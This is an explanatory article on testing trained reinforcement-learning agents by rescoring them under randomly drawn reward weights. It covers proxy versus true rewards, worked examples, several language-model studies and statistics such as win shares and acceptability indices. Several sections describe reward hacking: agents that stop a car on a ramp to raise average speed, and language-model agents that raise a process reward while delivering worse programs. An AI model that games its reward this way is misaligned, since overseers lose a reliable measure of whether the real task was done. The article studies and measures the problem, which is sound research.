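# Testing trained agents under randomly varied reward weights

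## Weighted rewards and the reason for varying the weights

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after every action. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. In many applications, the reward is a sum of several measured quantities, each multiplied by a weight. A person picks these weights, and another sensible person might have picked different ones. Testing under randomly varied reward weights checks how much a trained agent's score depends on that choice. The tester draws many other plausible sets of weights and scores the same agent under each.

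An agent chooses its actions using a policy, which gives the probability of taking each available action in every situation. The policy is nearly always a neural network, and "agent" and "policy" mean the same thing where no confusion arises. The agent is trained to increase its discounted total reward, in which later rewards count for less. The traffic experiments described below use a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward one hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

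### A reward for merging cars

One example is a simulated highway with an on-ramp. The simulation runs on *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017), a framework for studying traffic in which a few automated cars drive among many human ones. Most of the simulated cars follow a standard formula for human driving, which makes them go as fast as possible but slow down when too close to the car ahead. The agent controls the automated cars. It observes the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly in front of and behind it, then sets each automated car's acceleration.

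What should the reward be? Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that a reward for a self-driving car would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and more, and that many of these are hard to measure and need careful weighing against each other. Some of them also conflict, as safety and efficiency do in the account that *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives of driving rewards. A training algorithm needs a single number to maximise. So designers measure each quantity separately, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. For the merging simulator, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give the weights as 1, 1 and 0.1:

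reward = 1 × speed + 1 × gentle acceleration + 0.1 × headway

Each measured quantity is a reward component. The speed component is the average speed of all the cars. The acceleration component penalises hard acceleration. Headway is the time gap between one car and the next. It belongs in a merging reward because small gaps lead to bunching, which can set off stop-and-go waves, as *Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination from Pixels* (2023) explains for a similar road. The nominal weights are the ones used during training, here 1, 1 and 0.1.

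No theory of traffic yields a weight of 0.1. The number even depends on units, since 0.1 on seconds of headway is a different trade-off from 0.1 on tenths of a second. *Co-Optimization of On-Ramp Merging and Plug-In Hybrid Electric Vehicle Power Split* (2022) gives an unusually open account of how it set its weights. It tuned them in order of priority, with safety and traffic flow first, passenger comfort second and energy saving last, and ended up with values such as 0.015 for merging midway between two cars at the right speed. That order is easy to defend, but it would justify 0.02 just as well as 0.015.

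### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The proxy reward is the one the designer writes down and trains on. The true reward is the one that would express what the designer wants. Outside the laboratory, nobody has the true reward written down, so designers use proxies. In experiments, researchers choose a second reward to stand in for the true reward, hide it during training and use it afterwards for scoring. For the merging simulator, the second reward replaces speed with commute time and keeps everything else the same, including the weights.

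Rewarding average speed instead of short commutes can make some trips longer. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that small neural networks learned to merge the automated car onto the highway, slowing the other cars a little, while larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp and leave it there. Stopping the car can raise the average speed. For example, suppose nineteen cars drive at 20 metres per second on the highway and a twentieth waits to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 18, the average speed is 18. If it never moves, the average is 19, but the commute of whoever sits in the stopped car grows without limit.

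Laidlaw and colleagues measured the damage in a version of this simulator whose true reward is negative commute time. Agents trained on the proxy alone scored about −57,000 on it, the median of five training runs. A policy that imitates the human driving formula scored −2,280, and agents trained directly on the true reward scored about −930. They define reward hacking as optimising a proxy and getting a policy that does worse on the true reward than a reference policy, meaning an ordinary existing way of acting, such as the human-imitating policy here. They also require the proxy and true reward to be correlated in the situations the reference policy visits, which rules out rewards that nobody would have taken for a stand-in. The bar is deliberately low, so an agent that drives better than people but well short of the best possible is not reward hacking.

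*Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (2021) had already found a milder problem with rewarding speed. It compared three rewards against all-human traffic in a simple merge. The reward for average speed produced the highest average speed of the three, but significantly fewer cars entered and left the road than with human drivers alone. A reward for outflow improved all three measures.

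### Wrong weights, wrong quantities, too narrow a scope

Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies into three kinds and illustrate each with traffic.

- **Misweighting.** The proxy contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions. If the city cares about commute time and about acceleration (because hard acceleration burns fuel), a proxy with too small a weight on acceleration under-penalises emissions.
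- **Ontological misspecification.** The proxy captures the right idea through the wrong quantity, for example by measuring congestion as low average speed when long commutes are what matters. The stopped car on the ramp is a case of this.
- **Scope misspecification.** The proxy measures the right thing in too small an area. A city that monitors speed only on its highways may push the congestion onto local streets.

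To see how often such errors do harm, they wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulators: traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the matching true reward. They also varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the networks' parameter counts over two to four orders of magnitude. As further checks, they changed the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions, and the quality of their observations.

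| Kind of error | Proxies | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong quantities | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Too narrow a scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 9 | 5 | 4 |

More capable agents tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. The last column counts the cases in which this happened abruptly, with the agent switching to a different kind of behaviour past some network size and the true reward dropping sharply. In the COVID simulator, for example, larger networks learned to impose restrictions early, before the public could see any sign of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it had a political cost that the proxy left out.

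The table's nine hand-made cases are too few to show that wrong weights are the least serious problem for a designer, and the researchers chose how wrong to make the weights. The number of harmful cases also depends on which capability they vary. When Pan and colleagues enlarged the network for Riverraid, they recorded no harm from a proxy with too little weight on smooth movement, but when they lengthened the training instead, the true reward first rose and then fell.

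Whether a proxy has the wrong weights or the wrong quantities also depends on which components are listed. In the version of the COVID simulator that Liu and colleagues use, the proxy gives infections a weight of 10, low restriction levels 0.1 and smooth policy changes 0.01, and the true reward adds political cost with a weight of 10. The proxy can equally be described as including political cost with a weight of zero. Similarly, in the merging example, if the components are speed, commute time, acceleration and headway, in that order, the proxy has weights (1, 0, 1, 0.1) and the true reward has weights (0, 1, 1, 0.1). A tester who reweights only speed, acceleration and headway will therefore never score the agent on commute time, however many draws they make.

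In all of these experiments, the researchers choose which reward to call "true", and the choice can vary even within one simulator. Using a diabetes simulator, Pan and colleagues trained on health risk and took the expected cost of treatment as the true reward, to represent a patient who cannot afford much insulin. With an emergency visit priced at 1,350 dollars and a unit of insulin at 32 cents, the larger networks' safer treatment cost more. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with cost as the proxy and health as the true reward. Both choices are reasonable, since a real clinic would care about cost and health and would probably accept a range of exchange rates between them.

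These results are from 2022. Laidlaw and colleagues later reused the traffic, COVID and diabetes simulators to test a remedy for reward hacking. Liu and colleagues did so again in 2026 and also scored trained agents under many sampled weightings.

### Overfitting to the specified objective

If a designer would have accepted several weightings, one can test whether an agent has overfitted to the specified objective without knowing the true reward. The agent has overfitted if its lead under the nominal weights disappears under other weights the designer would also have accepted.

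Another example with invented numbers uses the merging reward. Over a run, agent A collects 10 points for speed, −4 for acceleration and −5 for headway, while agent B collects 8, −3 and −1. Under the nominal weights, A scores 10 − 4 − 0.5 = 5.5 and B scores 8 − 3 − 0.1 = 4.9, so A looks better. If the weight on headway rises from 0.1 to 0.3, A drops to 4.5 and B only to 4.7, so B looks better. The two tie at a weight of 0.25. A designer who would have accepted 0.3 just as readily has little reason to prefer A, which leads only because the nominal weight penalizes tailgating lightly.

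Overfitting in this sense and reward hacking can occur separately. If Agent A still drives better than people do on every measure that matters, it has overfitted without hacking the reward. The stopped car hacks the reward but may not have overfitted, since it may well keep its high score under many different weightings of speed, acceleration and headway.

The literature also uses "overfitting" for a different fault, in which the designer tunes the reward until it suits one learning algorithm. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues in 2023, defines a reward as overfitted to a set of learning conditions (an algorithm, its settings and an environment) if some other reward trains worse agents under those conditions but better ones over a wider range of conditions. Better agents are those that score higher on a fixed measure of success at the task.

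Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent must find food and water. Success is the number of steps the agent spends not hungry. Each reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' success, then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order. Switching between four algorithms, with 107 rewards, gave correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

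People make this mistake too. Of 30 practitioners who had an hour to design a reward for this grid world, 22 tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts. Of these 22, 15 had tried another reward that, under at least one standard algorithm, did much better than the one they submitted. Of all 30, 53 percent submitted rewards that failed to encode the task in at least one layout. One participant's reward made it optimal to stand at the water and drink forever. These failures usually happened because people scored how good each situation was and forgot that the agent adds up the scores over time.

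That study compared rewards of differing quality across algorithms, using a fixed measure of success. Varying the weights instead keeps the agent fixed and changes the measure of success. The first fault is still a reason to suspect the second. Of 24 experts whom Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, warn that a reward designed this way will tend to favour the algorithm its designer was using at the time. A nominal weight of 0.1 may therefore reflect what helped a particular algorithm learn as much as anyone's view of how much a safe gap matters. In that case, an agent that performs well only at exactly 0.1 has learned a trade-off that nobody particularly wanted.

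To run the test, the evaluator draws many weight vectors at random from a range the designer would accept. Under each draw, the evaluator scores the finished agent and a few others for comparison, including the reference policy, then checks how much the scores change from draw to draw and whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

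## Deciding what to vary: the scoring of a finished agent or its training

Researchers use the phrase "weight sensitivity" for two different experiments. In rescoring, the researcher changes only the weights used to score a finished agent. In retraining, the researcher changes the weights in the training reward, trains a new agent for each weighting, and compares the agents on one fixed measure.

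Rescoring tests an existing agent for overfitting to the specified objective. Retraining shows whether other weights would have led to a better or worse agent. The result of retraining depends on the whole training recipe, including the learning algorithm, the starting network and the length of training, so the weights may not be the cause of a bad result. The grid-world study by Booth and colleagues was a retraining experiment.

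Retraining and rescoring can give different answers, as the two merging agents from the earlier example show. Suppose training with a headway weight of 0.1 produces agent A, training with 0.3 produces agent B, and the two tie on the fixed measure, average commute time. A researcher who retrains will report that the weight makes no difference, while one who rescores A will report that its lead over B disappears once the weight passes 0.25. Both reports are correct, but a designer worried about tailgating needs the one from rescoring.

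### Rescoring recorded behaviour

Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE-DS*, did both a rescoring experiment and something halfway to retraining. GRACE-DS is a test environment for language-model agents that do routine data science. The agent receives a table, for example of bank customers, and has to write a program that predicts something about new rows, such as which customers will leave. It plans, inspects the data, builds models and repairs its code. Along the way it receives a process reward, which before penalties is

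process reward = 0.55 × performance + 0.15 × planning + 0.30 × code quality

Performance is the program's accuracy on data whose answers the agent cannot see. Automatic checks score planning and code quality, for instance by testing whether the plan mentions the right metric and whether the results are reproducible. When the agent has finished, the environment runs the agent's program once on a separate hidden test. The result is the end-to-end quality, on a scale where 0 matches a trivial baseline and 1 matches a strong reference solution. A run that never delivers a usable program scores 0.

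Tsymbalov and colleagues found that agents told to maximise the process reward gained a little of it but wrote worse programs. This result could have depended on the weights used (0.55, 0.15 and 0.30), so they swapped the weights on performance and code quality and recomputed the process reward from the recorded runs. They compared 480 matched pairs of runs, one with the instruction to maximise reward and one without. With the instruction, agents that knew nothing about the scoring criteria still gained 0.021 in process reward and lost 0.050 in end-to-end quality, while agents that knew the names of the criteria gained 0.026 and lost 0.039.

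Rescoring could change only the gains, because end-to-end quality does not use the weights. The gains are small, but their confidence intervals exclude zero. A more extreme agent, instructed to pursue reward and leave the task unsolved, had no measurable gain under the swapped weights, and its end-to-end quality fell by 0.083.

The researchers also rescored 3,360 recorded runs under 15 weightings to test how well the process reward tracks end-to-end quality within each task. The average rank correlation was 0.18 under the default weights and 0.13 after the swap. It ranged from 0.05, when only code quality counted, to 0.24, when only performance did. The process reward is therefore a weak guide to final quality under all 15 weightings, not just the default. Rescoring produced 50,400 scores without running any agent again, whereas a single run in the most successful setup took 101 seconds and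 43,000 tokens on average.

In the halfway experiment, the researchers ran one language model through 120 new episodes under each of the 15 weightings. They did not train the model, so the weights could affect its behaviour only through the feedback it read while working. End-to-end quality averaged 0.521 under the default weights and between 0.496 and 0.550 under the others, and none of these differences was statistically reliable. Quality was 0.529 even under a reward that ignored performance.

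The experiment does not show that it is safe to train a model on a reward that ignores performance. Training updates a network thousands of times to raise the reward, whereas the model here only saw a number and could disregard it. The confidence intervals also extend about 0.05 in each direction, so the experiment could have missed modest effects.

### Training a new agent for every draw

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, retrained on a larger scale and drew the weights at random. They used Reacher, a simulated robot arm that must move its tip to a target. The reward has three components: a penalty for distance from the target, a penalty for large actions, and a bonus for being at the target. For each of 128 draws, they picked the two penalty weights uniformly between 0 and 1 and the bonus weight uniformly between −1 and 1, then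 trained one policy. They scored all 128 policies on the true reward, which combines the same kinds of component in fixed proportions.

The outcome depended largely on the sign of the bonus weight. When the weight was negative, which should happen in about half the draws, the arm learned not to get too close to the target, and its true reward fell dramatically. Wulfe and colleagues show this in a scatter plot but don't give an average for either group. They kept the penalty weights positive because negative ones make the training problem unreasonable. For example, an arm rewarded for large actions will keep making them larger.

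Some policies with a positive bonus weight also did badly. These tended to have a large bonus weight and a small weight on distance, so the arm received almost no reward until it happened to touch the target, and had little to learn from before then. In the researchers' experience, such policies eventually reach a high score if trained for longer. The weights therefore described the goal acceptably but were a poor training signal for a run of that length. A table of final scores would not distinguish these policies from the ones that learned to avoid the target.

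This problem motivated the study. Wulfe and colleagues were testing a formula that measures how different two reward functions are without training anything, because judging a reward by the agent it produces mixes up faults in the reward with faults in the training.

Rescoring a finished arm could not have revealed the avoidance, which appears only when the arm is trained with a negative bonus weight. An arm trained on the true reward goes straight to the target. Rescoring it with a negative bonus weight lowers its score only because the formula now subtracts points for reaching the target, and the arm still goes there. Similarly, the fact that some arms learned too slowly is no reason to doubt a finished arm that learned its task under other weights.

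Varying the training also requires far more simulation than varying the scoring. Each Reacher policy took 10 million simulated steps to train and 1 million to evaluate, or about 1.4 billion steps for 128 weightings. Rescoring one finished policy under the same 128 weightings would take its 1 million evaluation steps and some arithmetic, since the recorded component totals can be reused for every weighting.

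### Language models retrained under other weights

Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning now often use a reward with several parts, and some check the weights by retraining under a few alternatives. Hou, Huai and colleagues (2026) did this in *CAREAgent* for a model that reads a patient's record and writes clinical orders, such as an electrocardiogram or a drug with its dose and frequency. They first trained the model to imitate worked examples, then applied reinforcement learning on 3,509 harder cases. The reward has three parts, each worth +1 or −1: correct format, sound reasoning and correct answer. They chose to weight these parts 1:3:6.

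The researchers repeated the reinforcement learning with ratios of 1:1:1 and 1:6:3. The fixed measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's orders that match reference orders with the share of reference orders the model finds. The last row of the table gives the scores of the model that had only imitated examples.

| Format : reasoning : answer | MedChain | Private hospital data | ClinicalBench |
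|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 : 6 | 31.75 | 23.75 | 31.86 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 30.36 | 22.74 | 27.86 |
| 1 : 6 : 3 | 29.57 | 22.93 | 27.69 |
| No reinforcement learning | 29.99 | 23.24 | 28.29 |

Five of the six results for the alternative ratios are below the last row. With 1:3:6, reinforcement learning added 3.6 points on ClinicalBench, a set of cases kept out of training. With either alternative, it lowered the score by about half a point. Going by these numbers, the choice of weights determined whether this stage of training was worth doing.

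Hou and colleagues suggest that too much weight on reasoning produces explanations that look coherent but lead to worse orders. That may be true, but the fixed measure, F1, favours their 1:3:6 ratio because it scores the answer, which has 60 percent of the weight under that ratio and 33 and 30 percent under the alternatives. A hospital that cared equally about sound reasoning and correct orders could not tell from F1 whether 1:6:3 was a poor choice. To find out, it would also have to score all three models on reasoning, then rescore them with different weights on the two scores.

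### How more weight on syntax led to worse syntax

In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained language models to turn a written description of a business process into a flowchart in a standard notation. An automatic evaluator scores each flowchart from 0 to 1 on syntax, readability and meaning. The syntax score is an average over 16 rules, such as having a start and an end. The readability score averages 15 measures of simplicity, and the meaning score averages seven measures of similarity to a reference flowchart. The reward is a weighted sum of the three scores, or −1 if the output is not a valid flowchart.

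The smaller of their two models, Llama 3.1 8B, reached a syntax score of 0.926 with equal weights. When the researchers gave syntax 60 percent of the weight and the other two 20 percent each, the score fell to 0.662. This is equivalent to the average chart breaking more than five rules out of 16, up from about one.

If training worked perfectly, this could not happen. Write S for a model's average syntax score and T for the sum of its other two scores, and leave invalid outputs aside for the moment. Let the equal-weight model have S₁ and T₁, and the syntax-heavy model S₂ and T₂. If each is the best possible model for its own weights, then

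S₁ + T₁ ≥ S₂ + T₂

3S₂ + T₂ ≥ 3S₁ + T₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives S₂ ≥ S₁, so raising the relative weight on a component cannot lower its score. A designer's trade-off would therefore improve syntax at the expense of readability or meaning, but here all three scores fell.

The published averages also let us rescore the four Llama models under one another's weights. In the next table, each row is a trained model and each column except the last is a set of scoring weights. The "heavy" weightings give 60 percent to one score and 20 percent to each of the other two. The averages cover only valid charts, and the last column shows how many of the 105 test descriptions produced one.

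| Trained with | Equal | Syntax-heavy | Readability-heavy | Meaning-heavy | Valid charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 102 |
| Syntax-heavy | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 82 |
| Readability-heavy | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 82 |
| Meaning-heavy | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 38 |

The equal-weight model scores highest in every column. Under the syntax-heavy weights it scores 0.86, while the model trained on those weights scores 0.68. Counting each invalid chart as −1, as the training did, widens the gap to 0.81 against 0.32. The syntax-heavy reward gave bad syntax low scores, and the same network could have produced much better charts, but training on that reward failed to find them.

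From the same numbers, a researcher who retrains will conclude that this system is extremely sensitive to its weights, while one who rescores the equal-weight model will find that it keeps its lead over these three rivals under all four weightings, with no sign of overfitting to equal weights.

Training goes so wrong because the algorithm can treat tiny differences in reward like large ones. For each description, the model writes four candidate charts. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each candidate's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the above-average candidates more likely. If the four rewards are 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, the best candidate gets a value of about +1.4 after the division and the worst about −1.4. Rewards of 0.800, 0.801, 0.801 and 0.802 give the same values, so a difference of a thousandth from the average affects the network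 as much as a difference of a fifth.

Rombach and colleagues think that after the imitation stage, the model's candidates for a given description probably have similar syntax scores. If syntax dominates the reward, the candidates' rewards are then close together, and the algorithm amplifies accidental differences between them. They add that all three scores depend on the same chart, so a change aimed at raising one score can damage the structure the others rely on. Once the model writes much the same poor chart for every description, all four candidates are poor, and comparing them doesn't show how to improve. This explanation fits the narrow cluster of low syntax scores they observed, but it remains a conjecture because they did not measure how much the candidates in a group differed during training.

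Other results in the study also point to unstable training rather than to the weights:

- With equal weights but without the imitation stage, Llama ended up at a syntax score of 0.664, almost exactly where the syntax-heavy weights had left it.
- The researchers programmed the equal-weight reward twice, in two mathematically identical versions. One gave a syntax score of 0.926 and the other 0.869.
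- The larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, scored 0.888 with equal weights and 0.881 with syntax-heavy ones, which is no real difference. It collapsed under equal weights instead, when the researchers stopped penalising invalid charts. It then produced charts with nearly identical syntax scores for every description.

Qwen also provides an example of a trade-off. When it was trained with readability-heavy weights instead of equal ones, its readability rose from 0.923 to 0.946 while its syntax fell from 0.888 to 0.812. Under the readability-heavy weights, the new model scores slightly higher than the equal-weight one, 0.848 to 0.845. The trade-off is therefore consistent with its reward, and a designer can reasonably ask whether it was worthwhile.

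Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default. Their evidence supports this for a small model with a short training run, and they acknowledge that ratios less uneven than 3:1:1 might not have failed. The evidence does not show that the three scores matter equally to anyone who uses the charts. The designer still has to decide how much each score matters, and can then use rescoring to pick among the trained models.

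### Hand-picked weightings and random draws

These language-model studies try very few weightings. Hou and colleagues compare their own ratio with two others, and Rombach and colleagues try equal weights and three versions of 3:1:1. The 15 weightings in GRACE-DS cover a broad range, including extremes such as giving all the weight to one component, but even these are a list that its designers drew up.

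The gaps grow quickly with the number of components. *MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reports on rare medical cases, with a six-part reward for its planning stage. Finding the right source article, supporting claims with evidence, covering the clinical facts and overall quality each get a weight of 0.20. Correct use of tools and placement of images each get 0.10. If the weights must be positive multiples of 0.1 that add up to 1, there are 36 possible weightings for three components and 126 for six. Nobody is likely to retrain a language model 126 times, so the researcher has to choose which weightings to test, and that choice can make the default look better than it is. Tsymbalov and colleagues guarded against this problem by fixing their default before the comparison and showing that it did not come out best.

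Random draws take that choice away from the researcher once the range is set. They also reach combinations that a researcher who changes one weight at a time would miss. In the Reacher experiment, agents learned slowly only when a large bonus weight was combined with a small distance weight, and either one alone might have looked harmless. Random draws, unlike hand-picked weightings, also support an estimate of how often an agent would fail. If an agent keeps its lead in all of 128 independent draws, one can be 95 percent confident that it would lose that lead in fewer than about 2.4 percent of the weightings in that range, counted by how likely each is to be drawn.

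Two agents trained with identical rewards can have syntax scores 0.057 apart, so training one agent per weighting cannot separate the effect of the weights from chance. A researcher who retrains therefore has to train several agents under each randomly drawn weighting, which multiplies an already large amount of computation. Rescoring avoids this problem because the agent never changes. Its only random error comes from the limited number of recorded runs, and recording more runs takes far less computation than training another agent.

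## Scoring one agent under many weightings from one set of runs

Rescoring is cheap because the weights enter an agent's score only at the end. Suppose the reward has components φ₁, φ₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and let γ be the discount factor. The score J of a policy π under weights w is its expected discounted total reward:

J(π, w) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (w₁φ₁ₜ + w₂φ₂ₜ + …) ]

Here t counts the steps and E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce. The weights are the same at every step of every run, so they come out of the sum and the average as constants:

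J(π, w) = w₁ E[ Σₜ γᵗφ₁ₜ ] + w₂ E[ Σₜ γᵗφ₂ₜ ] + … = w · ψ(π)

The list ψ(π) holds the component totals, the expected discounted amount of each component that the policy collects. The dot means to multiply each total by its weight and add the results. Only ψ requires simulation, so scoring the policy under a new weighting takes just a handful of multiplications.

The identity requires the agent's behaviour not to depend on w, which is true of a policy that has finished training. An agent that reads its own reward while it works, as the language models in GRACE-DS did, may act differently when the weights change, in which case it has a different ψ for each weighting.

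Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) named the totals "successor features" in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* and built a training method on them, noting that the decomposition had appeared before under other names. In one experiment, an agent moves through four rooms picking up objects of three classes. The reward for each class changes every 20,000 steps to a new random number between −1 and 1, for 250 tasks in all. The agent stores the totals of its old policies and multiplies them by the new weights, which immediately shows how good each old policy is at the new task. It earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019), describes the representation as a way to evaluate a policy quickly across many tasks,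 which is the only use a tester has for it.

Barreto and colleagues' agent, however, estimates its totals with a learned approximation, often a neural network, and these estimates can be noisy or consistently off. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) warns that relying on them can lead a user to pick the wrong policy and get less from it than expected. It recommends evaluating the finished policies separately and thoroughly, which requires fresh runs.

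### The procedure

1. Fix the agent and list every component whose weight might vary, including those with a nominal weight of zero, such as commute time in the merging example.
2. Run the agent n times from the starting situations it would meet in use. Record each component at every step, without its weight.
3. For each run, compute the discounted sum of each component. The runs must be long enough: with a discount factor of 0.99, everything after step 500 has less than 1 percent of the total weight.
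4. Average each sum over the n runs to estimate the component total. Its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of that sum from run to run.
5. Do the same for the reference policy and any other agents, with the same starting situations and random seeds if the simulator allows it.
6. Draw the weight vectors and multiply each one by every agent's totals. Use the same draws for all agents.

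To get the standard error of a score, the tester can apply the weights to each run's sums, which gives one score per run, and divide the standard deviation of those scores by the square root of the number of runs. Combining the standard errors of the totals as if they were independent is not safe, because the totals may be correlated. For instance, heavy traffic can mean less progress and more close calls in the same run. The same calculation on the run-by-run differences between two agents gives the standard error of one agent's lead over the other, and using the same seeds for both agents usually makes these differences less noisy.

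### Three driving agents

An invented example has three driving agents and three reward components: progress, minus jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and minus close calls. Jerk and close calls have minus signs so that a higher value is better for every component.

| | Progress | Minus jerk | Minus close calls | Nominal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
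| Agent A | 10 | −4 | −6 | 6.8 |
| Agent B | 8 | −3 | −1 | 6.3 |
| Reference policy | 6 | −2 | −2 | 4.6 |

Agent A was trained on the nominal weights and leads B by 0.5, but it also has six times as many close calls. Would it keep its lead under other weights the designer would have accepted?

### Why the mean score cannot answer this

The obvious thing to report is an agent's mean score over all the draws. But ψ is the same in every draw, so the identity gives

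E[w · ψ] = E[w] · ψ

The mean score equals the score under the mean weights. If the draws centre on the nominal weights, A's mean is 6.8 and B's is 6.3, however widely the weights vary. The equality holds for any shape of distribution and for weights that vary together. Means computed from a finite number of draws will differ slightly because of sampling noise.

If the draws do not centre on the nominal weights, the mean score shifts to the score under one other weighting, which the tester could have calculated without drawing anything. This can happen by accident when testers rescale each weight vector after drawing it, for example so that the weights add up to 1, because the average of the rescaled vectors may no longer be proportional to the nominal weights.

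### The share of draws that an agent wins

A's lead over B is 2w₁ − w₂ − 5w₃. Let each weight vary independently and uniformly by up to a fraction s on either side of its nominal value. With u₁, u₂ and u₃ standing for independent uniform numbers between −1 and 1, the lead becomes

lead = 0.5 + s(2u₁ − 0.5u₂ − u₃)

A does worst when progress has its lowest weight and the two penalties their highest. Measure how far a draw is from that corner by a, b and c, each between 0 and 2. Then A loses when

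2a + 0.5b + c < 3.5 − 0.5/s

At s = 0.2, the right-hand side is 1. The draws that A loses fill a pyramid in the corner of a cube of volume 8. The pyramid's volume is (0.5 × 2 × 1)/6 = 1/6, so A loses 1 draw in 48. At s = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.5. The pyramid now extends past two sides of the cube, and the part inside has a volume of 97/48, so A loses about a quarter of the draws.

| Range | A's mean lead over B | Standard deviation of the lead | Draws that A wins |
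|---|---|---|---|
| ±20% | 0.5 | 0.26 | 97.9% |
| ±50% | 0.5 | 0.66 | 74.7% |

The share of wins registers what the mean misses. A designer who would have accepted any weights within 20 percent can treat A's lead as solid. One who would have accepted anything within 50 percent is choosing an agent that loses a quarter of the time. (Which range is right depends on the designer, not on the arithmetic.)

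The share of draws that A wins doesn't show the size of its wins and losses. At ±50%, A leads by an average of 0.79 in the draws it wins and trails by an average of 0.35 in those it loses. An agent that wins narrowly and loses badly could also have a share of 74.7 percent, so the average margins should appear alongside the share.

More draws reduce the sampling error in the share, but they don't reduce errors in the component totals, because every draw uses the same totals. With 1,000 draws, the standard error from drawing is about 1.4 percentage points, and with 100,000 it is negligible. Suppose the sum of A's close calls has a standard deviation of 5 from run to run. After 100 runs, the standard error of that total is 0.5. If the true total is −5.5 instead of −6, A's share at ±50% is 79.5 percent, and if it is −6.5, the share is 69.9 percent. With only 100 runs, the decimal in a share of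 74.7 percent is therefore misleading even after a million draws, and the tester needs more runs to estimate the share more precisely.

### Why a small spread is a poor sign of robustness

Another natural statistic is the spread of an agent's scores across the draws. Let w̄ be the mean weights and Σ the covariance matrix of the weights, which holds their variances and how they vary together. Then

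Var(w · ψ) = E[ ((w − w̄) · ψ)² ] = ψᵀ E[ (w − w̄)(w − w̄)ᵀ ] ψ = ψᵀΣψ

For independent weights, this is the sum of each weight's variance times the square of the matching total. A uniform weight that varies by a fraction s has a standard deviation of s/√3 times its nominal value. At ±20%, the standard deviation of A's score is therefore

(0.2/√3) × √(10² + 2² + 1.2²) = 1.19

where 10, 2 and 1.2 are the sizes of A's totals multiplied by their nominal weights. B's standard deviation is 0.94 and the reference policy's is 0.70.

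This ranking doesn't measure robustness in the sense that matters here, so A's last place doesn't mean it is the least robust. Spread depends on the size of an agent's totals, and an agent that collects half as much of everything as A has half of A's spread. A car that never leaves the garage makes no progress, causes no jerk and has no close calls, so it scores zero under every weighting and has a spread of zero, the lowest possible.

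A's score varies widely from draw to draw, mainly because A makes a lot of progress and the weight on progress varies. Progress accounts for 95 percent of the variance and close calls for only 1.4 percent.

The spread also depends on the baseline the tester uses. If we subtract the reference policy's score from every agent's score in each draw, A's totals become (4, −2, −4), and its standard deviation at ±20% falls from 1.19 to 0.48. B's falls from 0.94 to 0.24. The agents' behaviour and A's lead over B in each draw stay the same. Subtracting A's score instead would give A a spread of zero.

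Liu and colleagues report the mean and variance of each agent's reward over sampled weightings, with rewards normalised to the reference policy, and they take lower variance as a sign of more reliable performance. Low variance means that an agent's score is predictable, but it is a reason to prefer the agent only if the score is also good. Even then, another agent may score higher under some weightings.

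The spread of a lead is more useful, since subtracting one agent's score from another's cancels the zero point. A's lead over B averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.26 when the weights vary by ±20% and 0.66 when they vary by ±50%. In the wider range, a drop of less than one standard deviation from the average lead would put B ahead.

### Acceptability indices

Counting wins over random weights is an established method in multicriteria decision analysis, which helps people choose among options with several merits and drawbacks. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, designed a version for groups of decision makers who do not state their preferences. It works out which weights would make each option the best, whereas the usual approach asks people for weights and computes the best option from them. Tervonen (2007), in *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability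 Analysis*, lists uses from siting harbours and waste plants to choosing lifts for high-rise buildings, and traces similar ideas back to 1973.

The method's main output is the acceptability index, the probability that an option comes first when the weights are random:

acceptability of A = P( w · ψ(A) is the highest score of all )

Lahdelma and Salminen (2001), in *SMAA-2*, extended this to every rank, because an index of first places can favour extreme options over good compromises. The three driving agents have these rank shares at ±50%:

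| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 74.7% | 23.5% | 1.8% |
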